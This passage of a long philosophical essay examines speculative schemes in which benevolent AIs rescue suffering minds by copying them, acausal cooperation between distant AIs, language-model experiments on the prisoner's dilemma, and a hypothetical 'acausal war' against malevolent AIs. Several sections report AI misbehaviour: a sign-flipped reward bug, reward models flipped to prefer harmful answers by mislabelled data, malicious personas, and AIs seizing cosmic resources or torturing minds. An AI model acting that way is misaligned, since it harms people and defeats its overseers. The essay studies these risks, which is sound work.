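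It also gives later moments more weight than earlier ones, since each moment counts once for itself and again in the future of every moment before it. With γ = 1, the last of ten moments counts ten times as much as the first. A two-moment life that goes from −100 to +100 scores +100, while one that goes from +100 to −100 scores −100. Chan thinks it is fair for a later moment to count more, because it belongs to more futures, and he likes that the measure favors lives that improve. But an hour of pain in early childhood then matters far less than the same hour on a deathbed. A lower γ limits the difference. With γ = 0.9, no moment can count more than ten times as much as the first, however long the life lasts.

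Moreno, in *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, argues that prudence runs into the same problems as population ethics, because a person's choices affect how many stages her life will have as well as how good each one is, just as a society's choices affect how many people there will be. If so, building an ethics on prudence may bring back the difficulties Chan hoped to avoid.

### Merging many minds into one

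Chan's main case against standard utilitarianism compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone is about to die except one person, who will go on to suffer in hell. In the second, everyone merges into the mind that goes to hell. That mind's experiences are exactly the same in both cases, so on a total view the two outcomes are equally bad. Chan thinks the second is much worse, because everyone would then be heading for hell.

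According to Chan, a working paper by the philosopher Tim Campbell of the Institute for Futures Studies describes a similar case, in which 1,000 people merge into one being who suffers. Campbell considers three methods of adding up welfare and argues that none of them works. Chan agrees, partly for different reasons, and offers his own theory instead.

Suppose the suffering is worth −1,000. Under Chan's formula with γ = 1, each person who is about to become the suffering mind has that −1,000 in their future. One person going to hell therefore contributes −1,000, and 1,000 people who merge contribute −1,000,000. The suffering mind's own moments count the same in both cases. A defender of the total view can reply that the merger adds no suffering to the world, and that a person's future is bad only because of the experiences in it. Chan replies that people have a point of view, and that two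 people on their way to hell are worse off than one.

Some readers doubted that very different minds could merge. Chan needs only near-copies, which could become one mind if someone erased the difference between them. If very different minds can also gradually become near-copies, any two minds could merge.

Merging has the opposite effect on the rescue. If all 10,000 rescue copies soon merge into one happy life, then on the total view, nearly all the happiness is lost. Under Chan's formula, the ten painful moments keep their value because each is still just as likely to lead to that happy life. An AI that accepted Chan's theory could therefore use far less computing power. One correspondent suggested to Turchin that a benevolent AI short of resources might fuse everyone it saved into a single, very simple state of contentment. Turchin objected that one simple eternal bliss would not be far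 from death.

Another worry is that repeated splitting and merging could inflate the score, but Chan avoids this because the probabilities at each step add up to one. When a mind splits, its copies share its future, and when they merge, their shares add up again. If a mind splits in two and merges again 1,000 times, there are 2^1,000 paths to its final state, and counting every path would enormously multiply the value of its future.

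A smaller loophole remains, because each brief copy still counts as its own type if it feels slightly different from the others. In a small world, an AI could create 1,000 slightly different relieved moments and merge them into one life worth 1,000. With γ = 1, each of the 1,000 moments has that whole life in its future, so together they are worth about a million, even though the AI has run only 999 extra moments of experience.

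The loophole exists because a tiny difference can create a new type. *(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* imagines 99 copies who differ only in the number each sees on a hundred-sided die. If each die is locked in a box, the copies become more alike, and the sturdier the box, the more alike they are. In Chan's theory, the copies would be one type while the boxes were shut and 99 types once the boxes were open, even though the numbers don't affect anyone's welfare.

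### What else could the computing do?

Turchin accepts that a war against malevolent AIs could use up almost all the resources of an observable universe. Those resources could instead support new people much happier than the rescued ones, or projects that nobody can yet imagine. An AI that took over that much of the universe could also prevent alien civilisations from ever arising.

In a discussion of his forum post, he worried that universes could fill up with simulations meant to save every ant that ever lived. He suggested that benevolent AIs could limit the resources they devote to past suffering, or that some of them, chosen at random, could opt out. But any limit reduces the number of rescue copies, and the rescue can dominate the sufferer's prospects only if most AIs keep contributing.

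Another commenter pointed out that computing used for rescue copies can't also extend existing people's lives. In the example, the 10,000 rescued lives use enough computing for ten million happy moments. The AI could instead make one copy for each painful moment and let each of the ten copies live for a million moments. On a total view, the two plans are equally good.

Chan's theory can favour either plan, depending on γ. With γ = 1, the long lives raise the value of each painful moment from about 900 to almost a million, even though the woman's chance of relief at each step falls from 0.999 to a half. With γ = 0.99, a life of a million happy moments and a life of a thousand are both worth about 100, so making a thousand copies is much better. Turchin's preference for many copies therefore suits a sufferer who cares mainly about the next few moments, as someone on fire probably would, but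 a more patient one might choose a lower chance of a much longer life.

Turchin would wait for a superintelligence that has been proven benevolent and let it decide whether the rescue is good. He does not want anyone to build the rescue into an AI in advance.

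## How could AIs that never interact cooperate?

A benevolent AI that decides the rescue is worth attempting doesn't know who the victims are. It can either make relieved minds of every kind that a victim might need, or leave some of those kinds to other AIs, which it also can't contact.

### Covering every possible mind

Paul Almond imagines a technician who fills a brain-scan file with random bits. Under the many-worlds interpretation, a single run produces every possible mind. But a mind that takes B bits to describe is one of 2^B possible files, so it gets only 1/2^B of the weight of the world the technician started in. Turchin calls this "measure decline". He uses 10^15 as the exponent, but it should be eight times larger, because 10^15 is the size of a typical mind in bytes, not bits.

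A fall in measure this large makes the rescue worthless for someone in pain, because the successor who is still in pain keeps the full measure of her own world. A dead person has no such competing successor, but Turchin notes that many authors treat a large enough fall in measure as equivalent to death.

His remedy is for many AIs to make random minds at once. In his example, Bob wants to resurrect his friend John S. but remembers only that the surname was Smith or Simpson. The surname stands for everything about a mind that is missing from the records. Bob lets a quantum coin decide, so John Smith returns with half the measure he had before. But in another universe, identical except that the dead friend was John Simpson, that universe's Bob tosses a coin too.

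| | Friend who died | Smith created | Simpson created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's universe | Smith, measure 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other Bob's universe | Simpson, measure 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 1 of each | 1 | 1 |

Together, the two universes get back as much of each man as they lost. Each Bob only has to make one random mind and treat it well. Benevolent AIs could divide up the victims of malevolent AIs in the same way. Each would pick minds at random and create successors who are relieved of their suffering.

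The sums work out because the two universes have equal weight and the coin is fair. If the friend had been a Smith in two-thirds of such universes, fair coins would bring back only three-quarters of the Smiths and one and a half times as many Simpsons as had died. The AIs therefore have to draw minds in the proportions in which victims occur, but none of them can survey the multiverse to measure them. Simulating human history might give a fair estimate for people who died in fires, but it wouldn't help with minds that a malevolent AI invented to torture.

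Random choice also leaves gaps. Suppose the AIs make M picks in total from N equally likely minds. Any given mind escapes one pick with probability 1 − 1/N, and it escapes all of them with probability

(1 − 1/N)^M ≈ e^(−M/N)

| Picks per possible mind (M/N) | Share of minds that every AI misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^434 |

With an average of one random pick per mind, more than a third of the victims get no rescue copy, while about a quarter get two or more. Turchin replies that quantum devices avoid this unevenness, because every outcome occurs in some branch and each mind gets exactly its share. That is correct under the many-worlds interpretation, but if the copies are instead spread across a very large space and each device has only one outcome, the copies are still distributed unevenly. The unevenness would hardly matter if the AIs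 aimed for 1,000 rescue copies per victim, because chance would typically change that number by only about 32.

The difficulty is the size of N, which doubles with every extra bit needed to describe a mind. A hundred unknown bits allow about 10^30 different minds. Turchin estimates that a few gigabytes of missing data would require running about 10^(10^9) random generators. With 10^15 unknown bits, N is about 10^(3 × 10^14), and an AI that could create 10^50 minds would reduce that exponent of 300 trillion by only 50. Even all the AIs in the observable universe couldn't create every mind on the list, so the scheme needs a multiverse roughly as large as the list.

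Information about a victim helps far more than computing power, because each reliable bit halves the number of candidate minds. Ignoring differences that nobody would notice shortens the list further. An infinite multiverse has room for enough AIs, but it also contains more victims, and a victim's prospects still depend on the number of rescue copies per victim.

### Dividing the work

Turchin notes that Bob could cheat by making no random mind and still expect some other Bob to recreate his friend. If the AIs knew how common cheating was, those with more resources could make extra minds to compensate. Whether an AI is tempted to cheat depends on its goals.

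Take an AI that cares equally about victims everywhere. Suppose K victims in different places are in exactly the same painful state, and AIs make n rescue copies for each of them. By Turchin's memory criterion, every copy continues all K victims, and each victim has a chance of n/(n + 1) of relief. The expected number of relieved victims is therefore Kn/(n + 1), and one extra copy raises it by about

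1/(n + 1)^2

An extra copy is worth one rescue if nobody else is helping, a quarter of one if there is already one copy per victim, and about a millionth of one if there are a thousand per victim. The AI should keep making copies until the next one is no longer worth the computing power. It therefore needs to estimate how many copies the others are making, but it doesn't need to influence them. Causal decision theory (CDT) is enough for this, provided the AI counts a victim's better prospects as an effect of making the copy, even though nothing it does reaches her. AIs with this goal and the same trade-off between copies and computing power would all stop at the same number of copies per victim, n, and none would gain by making more or fewer.

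AIs that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. An oil trillionaire writes to 20 people and promises each person who replies a billion dollars, but only if exactly five of them reply. They can't communicate. If they all reason alike and choose the same definite answer, either all 20 reply or none do, and nobody gets anything. Their best strategy is for each to reply with a probability of one in four, which produces exactly five replies about 20 per cent of the time.

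If each letter has a number from 1 to 20 on the back, the players can do much better. Those with numbers 1 to 5 can reply, because that is the most obvious group of five. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. The AIs could find an obvious order for the minds, since each mind's file is a long binary number. But the AIs have no numbers of their own that they could use to divide the list. They have to choose at random, and if together they make as many picks as there are minds, they miss 37 per cent of the minds, which they would have covered by dividing a shared list.

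Oesterheld separates problems of this kind from those in which each agent's contribution adds to the total. On a total view of wellbeing, the happy lives that different AIs create add up, so each AI can create as many as its resources allow without thinking about the others. The rescue is harder to coordinate because each additional copy is worth less than the one before.

### Serving someone else's goal

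Bob wants his own friend back and doesn't care about a stranger called John Simpson. With a realistic number of possible minds, Bob's generator has almost no chance of producing his friend, so running it uses his resources to benefit somebody else. All the Bobs are better off if they all run generators, but each would be even better off leaving the work to the others.

Benevolent AIs could be in the same position if they care about different groups. An AI that cares only about humans might have to rescue creatures it doesn't care about, in the hope that the AIs protecting those creatures will rescue humans in return. Neither side can enforce this trade.

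Suppose helping costs an AI c, and being helped is worth b to it. Under EDT, it compares two expected values:

If I help: b × P(they help | I help) − c

If I do not: b × P(they help | I do not)

It should therefore help when

b × [P(they help | I help) − P(they help | I do not)] > c

The difference in brackets is 1 for perfect twins and 0 for agents whose choices are unrelated. In the earlier game between twins, any difference above 0.001 is enough to justify cooperating. Oesterheld gives an example in which each agent is 80 per cent likely to do what the other does. The difference is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so being helped must be worth more than five-thirds of what an agent gives up by helping.

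Under CDT, the AI doesn't help, because its act wouldn't change what the others do. The exception is when the others have yet to be copied from it. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns that someone will copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow. If she follows CDT, she will spend the day hypnotising herself into cooperating, because the copies will inherit whatever disposition she has by nightfall. In the same way, she could influence many-worlds branches that split off later, but not an AI that already exists in another region of space, since it doesn't descend from her.

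An AI that follows EDT can lose its reason to help by learning too much about what others will do. In another of Hofstadter's games, 20 people each send in a card. A card marked C gives every other player $2, and one marked D gives the sender $5. If everyone sends C, they get $38 each, and if everyone sends D, they get $5 each. Oesterheld adds a postal worker who is almost never wrong about what people will send. He tells a woman posting a C that 18 of the 19 other players will send D. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so under EDT she changes her card to D. She would also have changed it if he had said that everyone else would send C. He tells all the players what he expects, so nearly all of them send D.

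A superintelligence that can work out what other AIs will do is in the same position as the woman at the post office. Under UDT she would still send C, because the postal worker's news is better if everyone who reasons as she does ignores it.

An AI's knowledge of its own position can undermine cooperation in a similar way. Oesterheld describes a long line of players, each of whom can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Under EDT, players who don't know their places should give, because the person before them probably reasons as they do. But if they know their places, the first player keeps the $2, since nobody stands before her. The second realises that his choice has no bearing on hers and keeps the money too, and so does everyone after him, by the same reasoning. If they all follow UDT, they all give, including the first, who gets nothing for it. A benevolent AI whose own favourites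 are already safe everywhere would be like the first player. Under EDT it would have no reason to join a trade, however little effort its help would take.

UDT leaves open how much an AI should pretend not to know. If it disregards only what it has learned about the other AIs, it helps those that might have helped it. If it also disregards its own goals, it has none of its own to trade for and should serve everyone's goals according to some common standard.

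### Cooperation across a large universe

Superrationality is Hofstadter's word for cooperating because others who reason the same way will cooperate too. Oesterheld thinks it has few uses on Earth, where people usually have better evidence of what others will do than their own choices. A very large universe contains many agents about whom nobody has such evidence, and he argues that their existence could change what an agent ought to do.

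He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly, which is worth 1 to people with her values, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. One of those agents lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of misery, which that agent could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each should do what the other wants. Cooperation doesn't require pairs like this, because the agents that help an AI can be different from the ones it helps.

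One objection is that an AI's choice is very weak evidence of what any particular stranger will do. Oesterheld answers that there are a great many strangers. If an AI's decision to help raises the probability that each of a billion agents will help by 1 percentage point, the expected number of helpers rises by 10 million. This holds even if 99.99 per cent of all agents never consider the idea and benefit without helping.

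Whether the numbers solve the problem depends on who benefits. Suppose there are n agents, each able to help k others chosen at random, and one agent's decision makes each of the rest more likely to help by an amount d. That agent can expect about n × d extra helpers, but each has only a k/n chance of choosing it, so the value of the extra help is

n × d × (k/n) × b = d × k × b

The size of the universe cancels out. If d is 1 per cent and each agent can help only one other, then an agent must gain 100 times as much from being helped as it loses by helping.

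The number of agents does matter if many agents share each goal and care about it everywhere. Imagine a billion AIs, half with one goal and half with another. Each AI can add 1 to its own goal or 2 to the other one, and if it chooses one of these options, every other AI is 1 per cent more likely to make the same choice. An AI that serves the other goal can expect 5 million more AIs on the other side to serve its own, a gain of 10 million. It can also expect 5 million more on its own side to neglect their shared goal, a loss of 5 million. Its net gain is 5 million, and it would still gain if the correlation were much weaker.

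But if its choice makes AIs on its own side 1 per cent more likely to follow and those on the other side only 0.1 per cent more likely, it gains 1 million and loses 5 million. An AI therefore needs to know whether its decision is evidence of what AIs with different goals will do. Oesterheld doubts that agents correlate only with near-copies, which would mostly share their goals, because a decision theory such as EDT can be combined with almost any goal. He also grants that there is no agreed way to calculate these correlations.

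Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that agents who follow EDT would seek evidence about whether their correlations with other agents are high enough to make a deal worthwhile, if the evidence is easy to get and could change their minds. But an AI that wants to keep trading has a reason to avoid evidence that would predictably lead it to estimate very small correlations, as the postal worker's news does.

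Some correlations might be negative, so that others would be less likely to help if one AI did. There is a limit to how common this can be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Oesterheld measures the link between two agents by the covariance of their choices, counting help as 1 and refusal as 0. Averaged over all pairs of n agents, this can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero when n is a billion. An unusual AI's choices could still be negatively correlated with those of the others.

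A selfish player might also try to exploit the argument. Oesterheld imagines a man called Dennis who decides that the rational policy for everyone is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But anyone who reasons as he does will put in their own name, so his decision is evidence that a player called Dana has adopted the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dana" and will defect too.

It is harder to settle who should get how much. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who can send one another pieces of cake but can't talk:

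| Player | Taste | Owns at the start | Owns after one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vanilla worth twice as much as strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla |
| 2 | Strawberry worth four times as much as vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
| 3 | Likes both equally | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla |

Everyone prefers the last column to the one before it, but infinitely many other exchanges would also make everyone better off. Even if three players all want to cooperate, and all know that the others do too, each may send pieces of cake according to a different plan.

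Oesterheld proposes that all superrational agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, without favouring their own. If two AIs each gave their own goal extra weight, each would refuse to give up 100 units so that the other could have 101, and over many such choices both would end up worse off. But the sum depends on the scale used to measure each AI's goal. Multiplying all of an AI's numbers by 100 doesn't change its preferences, but it makes its goal count 100 times as much. The AIs would have to settle on a common scale without discussing it, and Oesterheld doesn't claim to have a complete solution.

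### Reasoning alike and predicting each other

Agents that are not copies of each other need a reason to believe that their decisions are correlated. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can make, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, both will defect, so the belief is false.

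He extends his theory to agents with different tastes by going back to Sleeping Beauty, who can buy a coupon each time she wakes. Suppose each version of her has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour, and liking it makes the coupon worth 5p more to her. The versions can still rely on deciding alike if the price is below about 67p or above about 72p. Between those prices they can't, because their tastes could lead them to different decisions. Two benevolent AIs with slightly different goals could likewise rely on each other in easy cases but not in close ones.

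Armstrong leaves out followers of causal decision theory because they would accept help and not return it. But he points out that their belief that everyone decides independently can also be seen as a self-confirming linking. Both AIs that believe in cooperation and AIs that don't can therefore be right, and an AI can't tell from the definition alone which belief the others have adopted. He doesn't extend the theory to linkings that are only likely, because agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains, and he doesn't solve that negotiation problem.

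Accurate prediction could replace similarity. A forum article called *acausal trade* describes agents that cooperate because each can somehow predict the other very well, and so knows the other will respond in kind. In the cooperation condition, if the other AI helps exactly when it predicts help and its predictions are right 80 per cent of the time, the difference in brackets is again 0.6. The postal worker's report gives the woman no reason to help the others, because he tells her what they will do whether or not she cooperates. She would have a reason if he predicted that they would help only if she did.

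Critch (2016) shows in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that mutual prediction can work when programs can read each other's code. Such prediction seems circular because, if each AI has to know what the other will do before it decides, neither can begin.

An earlier approach used a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a harmless comment to one of two copies makes them defect. Critch instead uses a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof, below some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

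It is much less obvious what happens when FairBot meets FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for the other, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them, like Critch himself, got the answer wrong at first. With a high enough limit on the length of proofs, the two programs cooperate. Leaving that limit aside, the argument runs as follows:

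1. Let p be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If p had a proof, each program would find it, and both would cooperate. So if p is provable, p is true.
3. Anyone who has read the two programs can prove step 2.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p.
5. So p has a proof. The programs find it and cooperate.

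Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proves a version for proofs of limited length. His result also covers pairs of quite different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and searches long enough to allow for the length of the other's code. Such programs are hard to exploit because they don't cooperate without a proof.

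The programs in the theorem read each other's code, which two AIs in separate universes can't do. At most, a benevolent AI could write out a program that a distant civilisation might plausibly build, then prove that this program would help it in return. The proof would be valid either way, but useful only to the extent that such programs exist. *Acausal trade* therefore requires each agent to infer some probability that a suitable partner exists. The partner also has to think of this AI among all the possible ones and reach the same conclusion about it. Critch's theorem makes this a little easier, since each side has to guess only that the other follows a rule like FairBot's, not every line of its code.

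### How language models reason about each other

Researchers have begun to test how existing AI systems play such games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions at each level. When they left similarity out of the instructions, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

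Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. They were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as CDT recommends, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but less as similarity rose further, and never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

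The models' written reasons were almost always about their own payoff and rarely about the common good. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. Kundu and colleagues describe this behaviour using a concept they call a similarity equilibrium. A shared strategy is stable if no player would gain by changing it, assuming each other player would make the same change with a probability equal to the similarity score. In the helping game, a player that stops helping saves c but, with that probability, loses b. Mutual help is therefore stable when the score times b is at least c, which is almost exactly the EDT condition.

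They also prove a limit on how far a group in such an equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome it could reach by all acting alike. With n players and a similarity score of s, each player falls short by at most 1 − s^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs. Two players who are 99 per cent similar can lose at most 1 per cent of that range, but 100 players with the same score could lose up to 63 per cent, and a million players have almost no guarantee. The models also cooperated less in a game with more than two players.

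Models need to judge similarity correctly, and they weren't good at this. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were purely random. When models compared their own reasoning with another model's, they systematically judged the two to be very similar. An AI that did this would help partners that didn't intend to help it.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with another instance of the same model if they expected the stranger's choices to match their own, so being the same model did not in itself produce cooperation. This is encouraging for trade between AIs with different origins, which would have to rely on related reasoning rather than a shared identity.

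Chan has also studied such cases, in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025). In a comment on other work in this area, he distinguishes tending to reason superrationally from being able to cooperate with a different model, which may require further, quite advanced abilities. A model that expects others to reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and he sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

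Training can also change which decision theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever its twin does. After training on such games, Kimi K2.6 was more sympathetic to CDT, even when it answered abstract questions about decision theory. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to EDT, which is some evidence of a trend the other way. A benevolent AI that hoped to trade with AIs elsewhere would have to guess how their makers had trained them.

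## What would benevolent and malevolent AIs fight over, and who would win?

If a benevolent AI can rescue a mind in pain by creating successors that remember the pain but no longer feel it, a malevolent AI can use the same method to harm a happy mind. Suppose a man is eating breakfast and will go on eating it in his own world, but an AI in another universe creates 1,000 minds that remember the breakfast and are now in agony. By Turchin's reasoning, the man should be about 99.9 per cent confident that he will be in agony next. Benevolent AIs can respond by creating relieved successors for each of these "capture copies", and malevolent AIs can respond by creating more capture copies. Turchin calls this contest an acausal war.

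### Competing for the next moment

Neither side can reach the other's computers. Each competes for measure by trying to make its own copies the larger share of every mind's successors.

A malevolent AI wouldn't need to know anything about its victims. Turchin describes a machine that makes random minds, as Almond's technician does, and then works out the most unpleasant conditions for each one. Across all quantum branches, one such machine tortures every possible mind, and extra machines increase the measure of the torture. If a mind from the machine seems to remember someone's last happy moment, it is a capture copy of that person. Benevolent AIs could use almost the same machine for rescues, so Turchin expects the side with more machines to win.

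A coalition of AIs would need to control as many observer-moments as possible to dominate. Both sides would therefore run vast numbers of simulations, and Turchin concludes that any conscious being could be sure it was living in one. He also expects them to create "anthropic monsters", minds with far more measure than usual. The name comes from the utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it all of them.

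In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) describes a different kind of "measure war", in which a benevolent AI makes so many simulated copies of a hostile young AI that the hostile AI can't tell whether it is in the real world. Turchin expects the benevolent AI to devote more resources to this war because it has more to lose. Human wellbeing is its main goal, while an AI that wants paperclips could treat humans well using about a millionth of its resources. This reasoning doesn't apply to the fight over suffering minds, because an AI whose main goal is suffering has as much at stake in each mind as a benevolent AI does and would be just as willing to devote resources to it.

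### A mind that moves between two states

A simple model shows what each side can achieve. Suppose a mind is always either happy or in pain. A painful moment has one painful successor in the mind's own world and r rescue copies elsewhere, so the chance of relief is p = r/(r + 1). A happy moment has one happy successor and m capture copies, so the chance of capture is q = m/(m + 1). If m is 0.001, the capture copies have a thousandth of the measure of the ordinary happy successor.

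In the long run, moves into pain must balance moves out of it. If x is the share of time in pain, then x × p = (1 − x) × q, which gives

x = q/(p + q)

| Rescue copies per painful moment (r) | Capture copies per happy moment (m) | Average happy spell, in moments | Share of time in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | no end | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 50% |
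| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 | just under 50% |

With no capture copies, the first rescue is permanent. With m = 0.001, the mind falls into pain about once every thousand steps and nearly always gets out at the next step. When each side makes 1,000 copies, the mind switches between paradise and agony at almost every step.

The last row counts against Turchin's argument that if a malevolent AI steals some minds from paradise, benevolent AIs will get them back almost immediately. They do, but the malevolent AIs then recapture the minds just as quickly. Making a thousand times more rescue copies hardly helps, because the chance of relief was already close to 1. Even unlimited rescue copies can't bring the share of time in pain below q/(1 + q).

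These figures divide a mind's chances again at each step, as Turchin does in his ten-step example. Counting all the minds instead favours the larger side more. If every mind gets its copies at every step and none ever ends, the ratio of happy to painful minds settles at √(r/m), and only about 3 per cent of minds in the last case are in pain. But the total number of minds would then grow more than 30,000-fold at every step, which no AI could sustain for long.

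To win against many capture copies, benevolent AIs would have to protect minds that are already happy. If each happy moment has m capture copies and benevolent AIs add g happy successors, the chance of capture falls to m/(m + 1 + g). With m = 1,000, they need to add about a million successors per happy moment to bring the share of time in pain back to 0.1 per cent.

Captors have a similar burden from the start, because they have to act on happy moments, while rescuers act only on painful ones. When a mind is in pain 0.1 per cent of the time, it has about 1,000 happy moments for each painful one. The rescuers make 1,000 copies for the painful moment. To bring the mind to an even split, captors must start by making 1,000 copies for each happy moment, or about a million in all. The rescuers' advantage shrinks as the captors succeed, and at an even split both sides need the same number of copies.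 It also shrinks if the benevolent AIs have to guard happy moments too.

### How rare are malevolent AIs?

Turchin gives two reasons why benevolent AIs would probably win, and treats either as sufficient. One is that malevolent AIs can't cooperate, perhaps because they are malevolent for different reasons. An AI that tortures people because of a programming error might have little in common with one that tortures them to extract concessions. But Oesterheld's case for cooperation between distant AIs depends on the AIs reasoning in similar ways, whatever their goals. An AI that became malevolent through a single error in its goals might still reason exactly as its designers intended.

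Captors also need less cooperation than Turchin's argument suggests. If two malevolent AIs happen to make painful successors for the same kind of moment, the copies add up even if neither AI has considered the other. Not cooperating would make malevolent AIs less efficient but wouldn't stop them.

Turchin's other reason is that all the malevolent AIs together have millions of times less measure than the benevolent AIs that cooperate. The model supports the view that this would be decisive, since a side with so much more measure could both rescue minds and guard them. He leaves out AIs that kill everyone painlessly, so the ratio compares malevolent AIs only with benevolent ones. If benevolent AIs are rare, malevolent ones have to be a million times rarer still for his ratio to hold.

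It is reasonable to think that malevolent AIs are rare, because an AI can't aim to make people suffer unless its goals refer to people and their feelings, and this is about as hard as giving it the goal of making them happy. Developers who fail at this will probably build an AI that pursues something unrelated to people. A sign error, such as a minus in place of a plus, produces a malevolent AI only if the developers have got nearly everything else right. Turchin's ratio holds only if such an error occurs in at most about one in a million of these nearly successful projects.

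Programmers have already made this mistake with a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward during training. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model close to natural language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that would get the worst possible ratings. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

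One accident doesn't establish an error rate, and the developers of a superintelligence would presumably check their work more carefully. Obscene text is also much less serious than torture. Still, the accident is a reason not to assume that the rate is below one in a million.

Bad training data can reverse a model's preferences without any error in the code. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, studied reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. They trained one on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. Before this training, the model never preferred the harmful answer in their tests. Afterwards, it preferred it in 86 to 97 per cent of cases across seven other subjects, including law, sport and home safety. It lost only about five points on a standard test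 of reward models, so an ordinary quality check might not have caught the change.

The reversal was far from complete. On broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, it preferred the harmful answer in only 17 per cent of cases after the medical training and 37 per cent after the financial training. Puri and Prakash also reversed the labels on purpose, and preferring bad advice is different from wanting suffering. Their result makes it less plausible that a malevolent AI could arise only through one very unlikely slip, but it is little help in estimating how often one would arise.

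The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, reports in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that models often take on malicious personas after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the group argues that a powerful AI with traits such as sadism or spite could cause outcomes much worse than the loss of everything valuable. It grants that findings about today's models might not apply to a superintelligence, whose character might be quite unlike anything human.

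A malevolent AI could also arise without any mistake in its design. If a cruel ruler controlled an obedient superintelligence, the ruler could order it to torture people. Even if malevolent goals are hard to specify, the ruler would need only an AI that understands and follows instructions.

Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence As a Cause or Cure For Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are about as probable as risks of human extinction. An s-risk doesn't require an AI that wants suffering, so this doesn't directly contradict Turchin. But anyone who accepts their claim and thinks extinction is a serious possibility would need a separate reason to think malevolent AIs are a million times rarer than benevolent ones.

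Turchin's evidence is that people today are typical observers and mostly not in agony, but this hardly counts against a multiverse in which half of all observers are in hell. He also mentions the objection that people who ask whether they are typical are not a random sample. They are mostly reasonably well, because someone in unbearable pain is unlikely to wonder about this.

The argument also applies to the benevolent side. If benevolent AIs had rescued so many minds that 99 per cent of observers in the multiverse were in paradise, a typical observer would be there, but most people today are not. A life that is neither heaven nor hell is some evidence that neither side has most of the measure, but it does not indicate which side has more. The ratio of a million to one is therefore an assumption, and the evidence about AI systems so far is too indirect to confirm it or rule it out.

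### Spending everything on one victim

Even with this ratio, Turchin concedes that a malevolent AI could succeed by spending all the resources of an observable universe on torturing one randomly chosen person. Suppose the benevolent side has a million times as many resources and spreads them evenly over a billion minds. Each mind then gets a thousandth of what the malevolent AI has in total. If we ignore the victim's ordinary successor, the painful share of her next moment is

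1/(1 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9 per cent

The other 999,999,999 minds are safe from this AI. If it spread its resources evenly instead, each of the billion minds would have a one in a million chance of pain. An average of 1,000 minds would then be in pain at each step, compared with one if the AI attacks a single victim.

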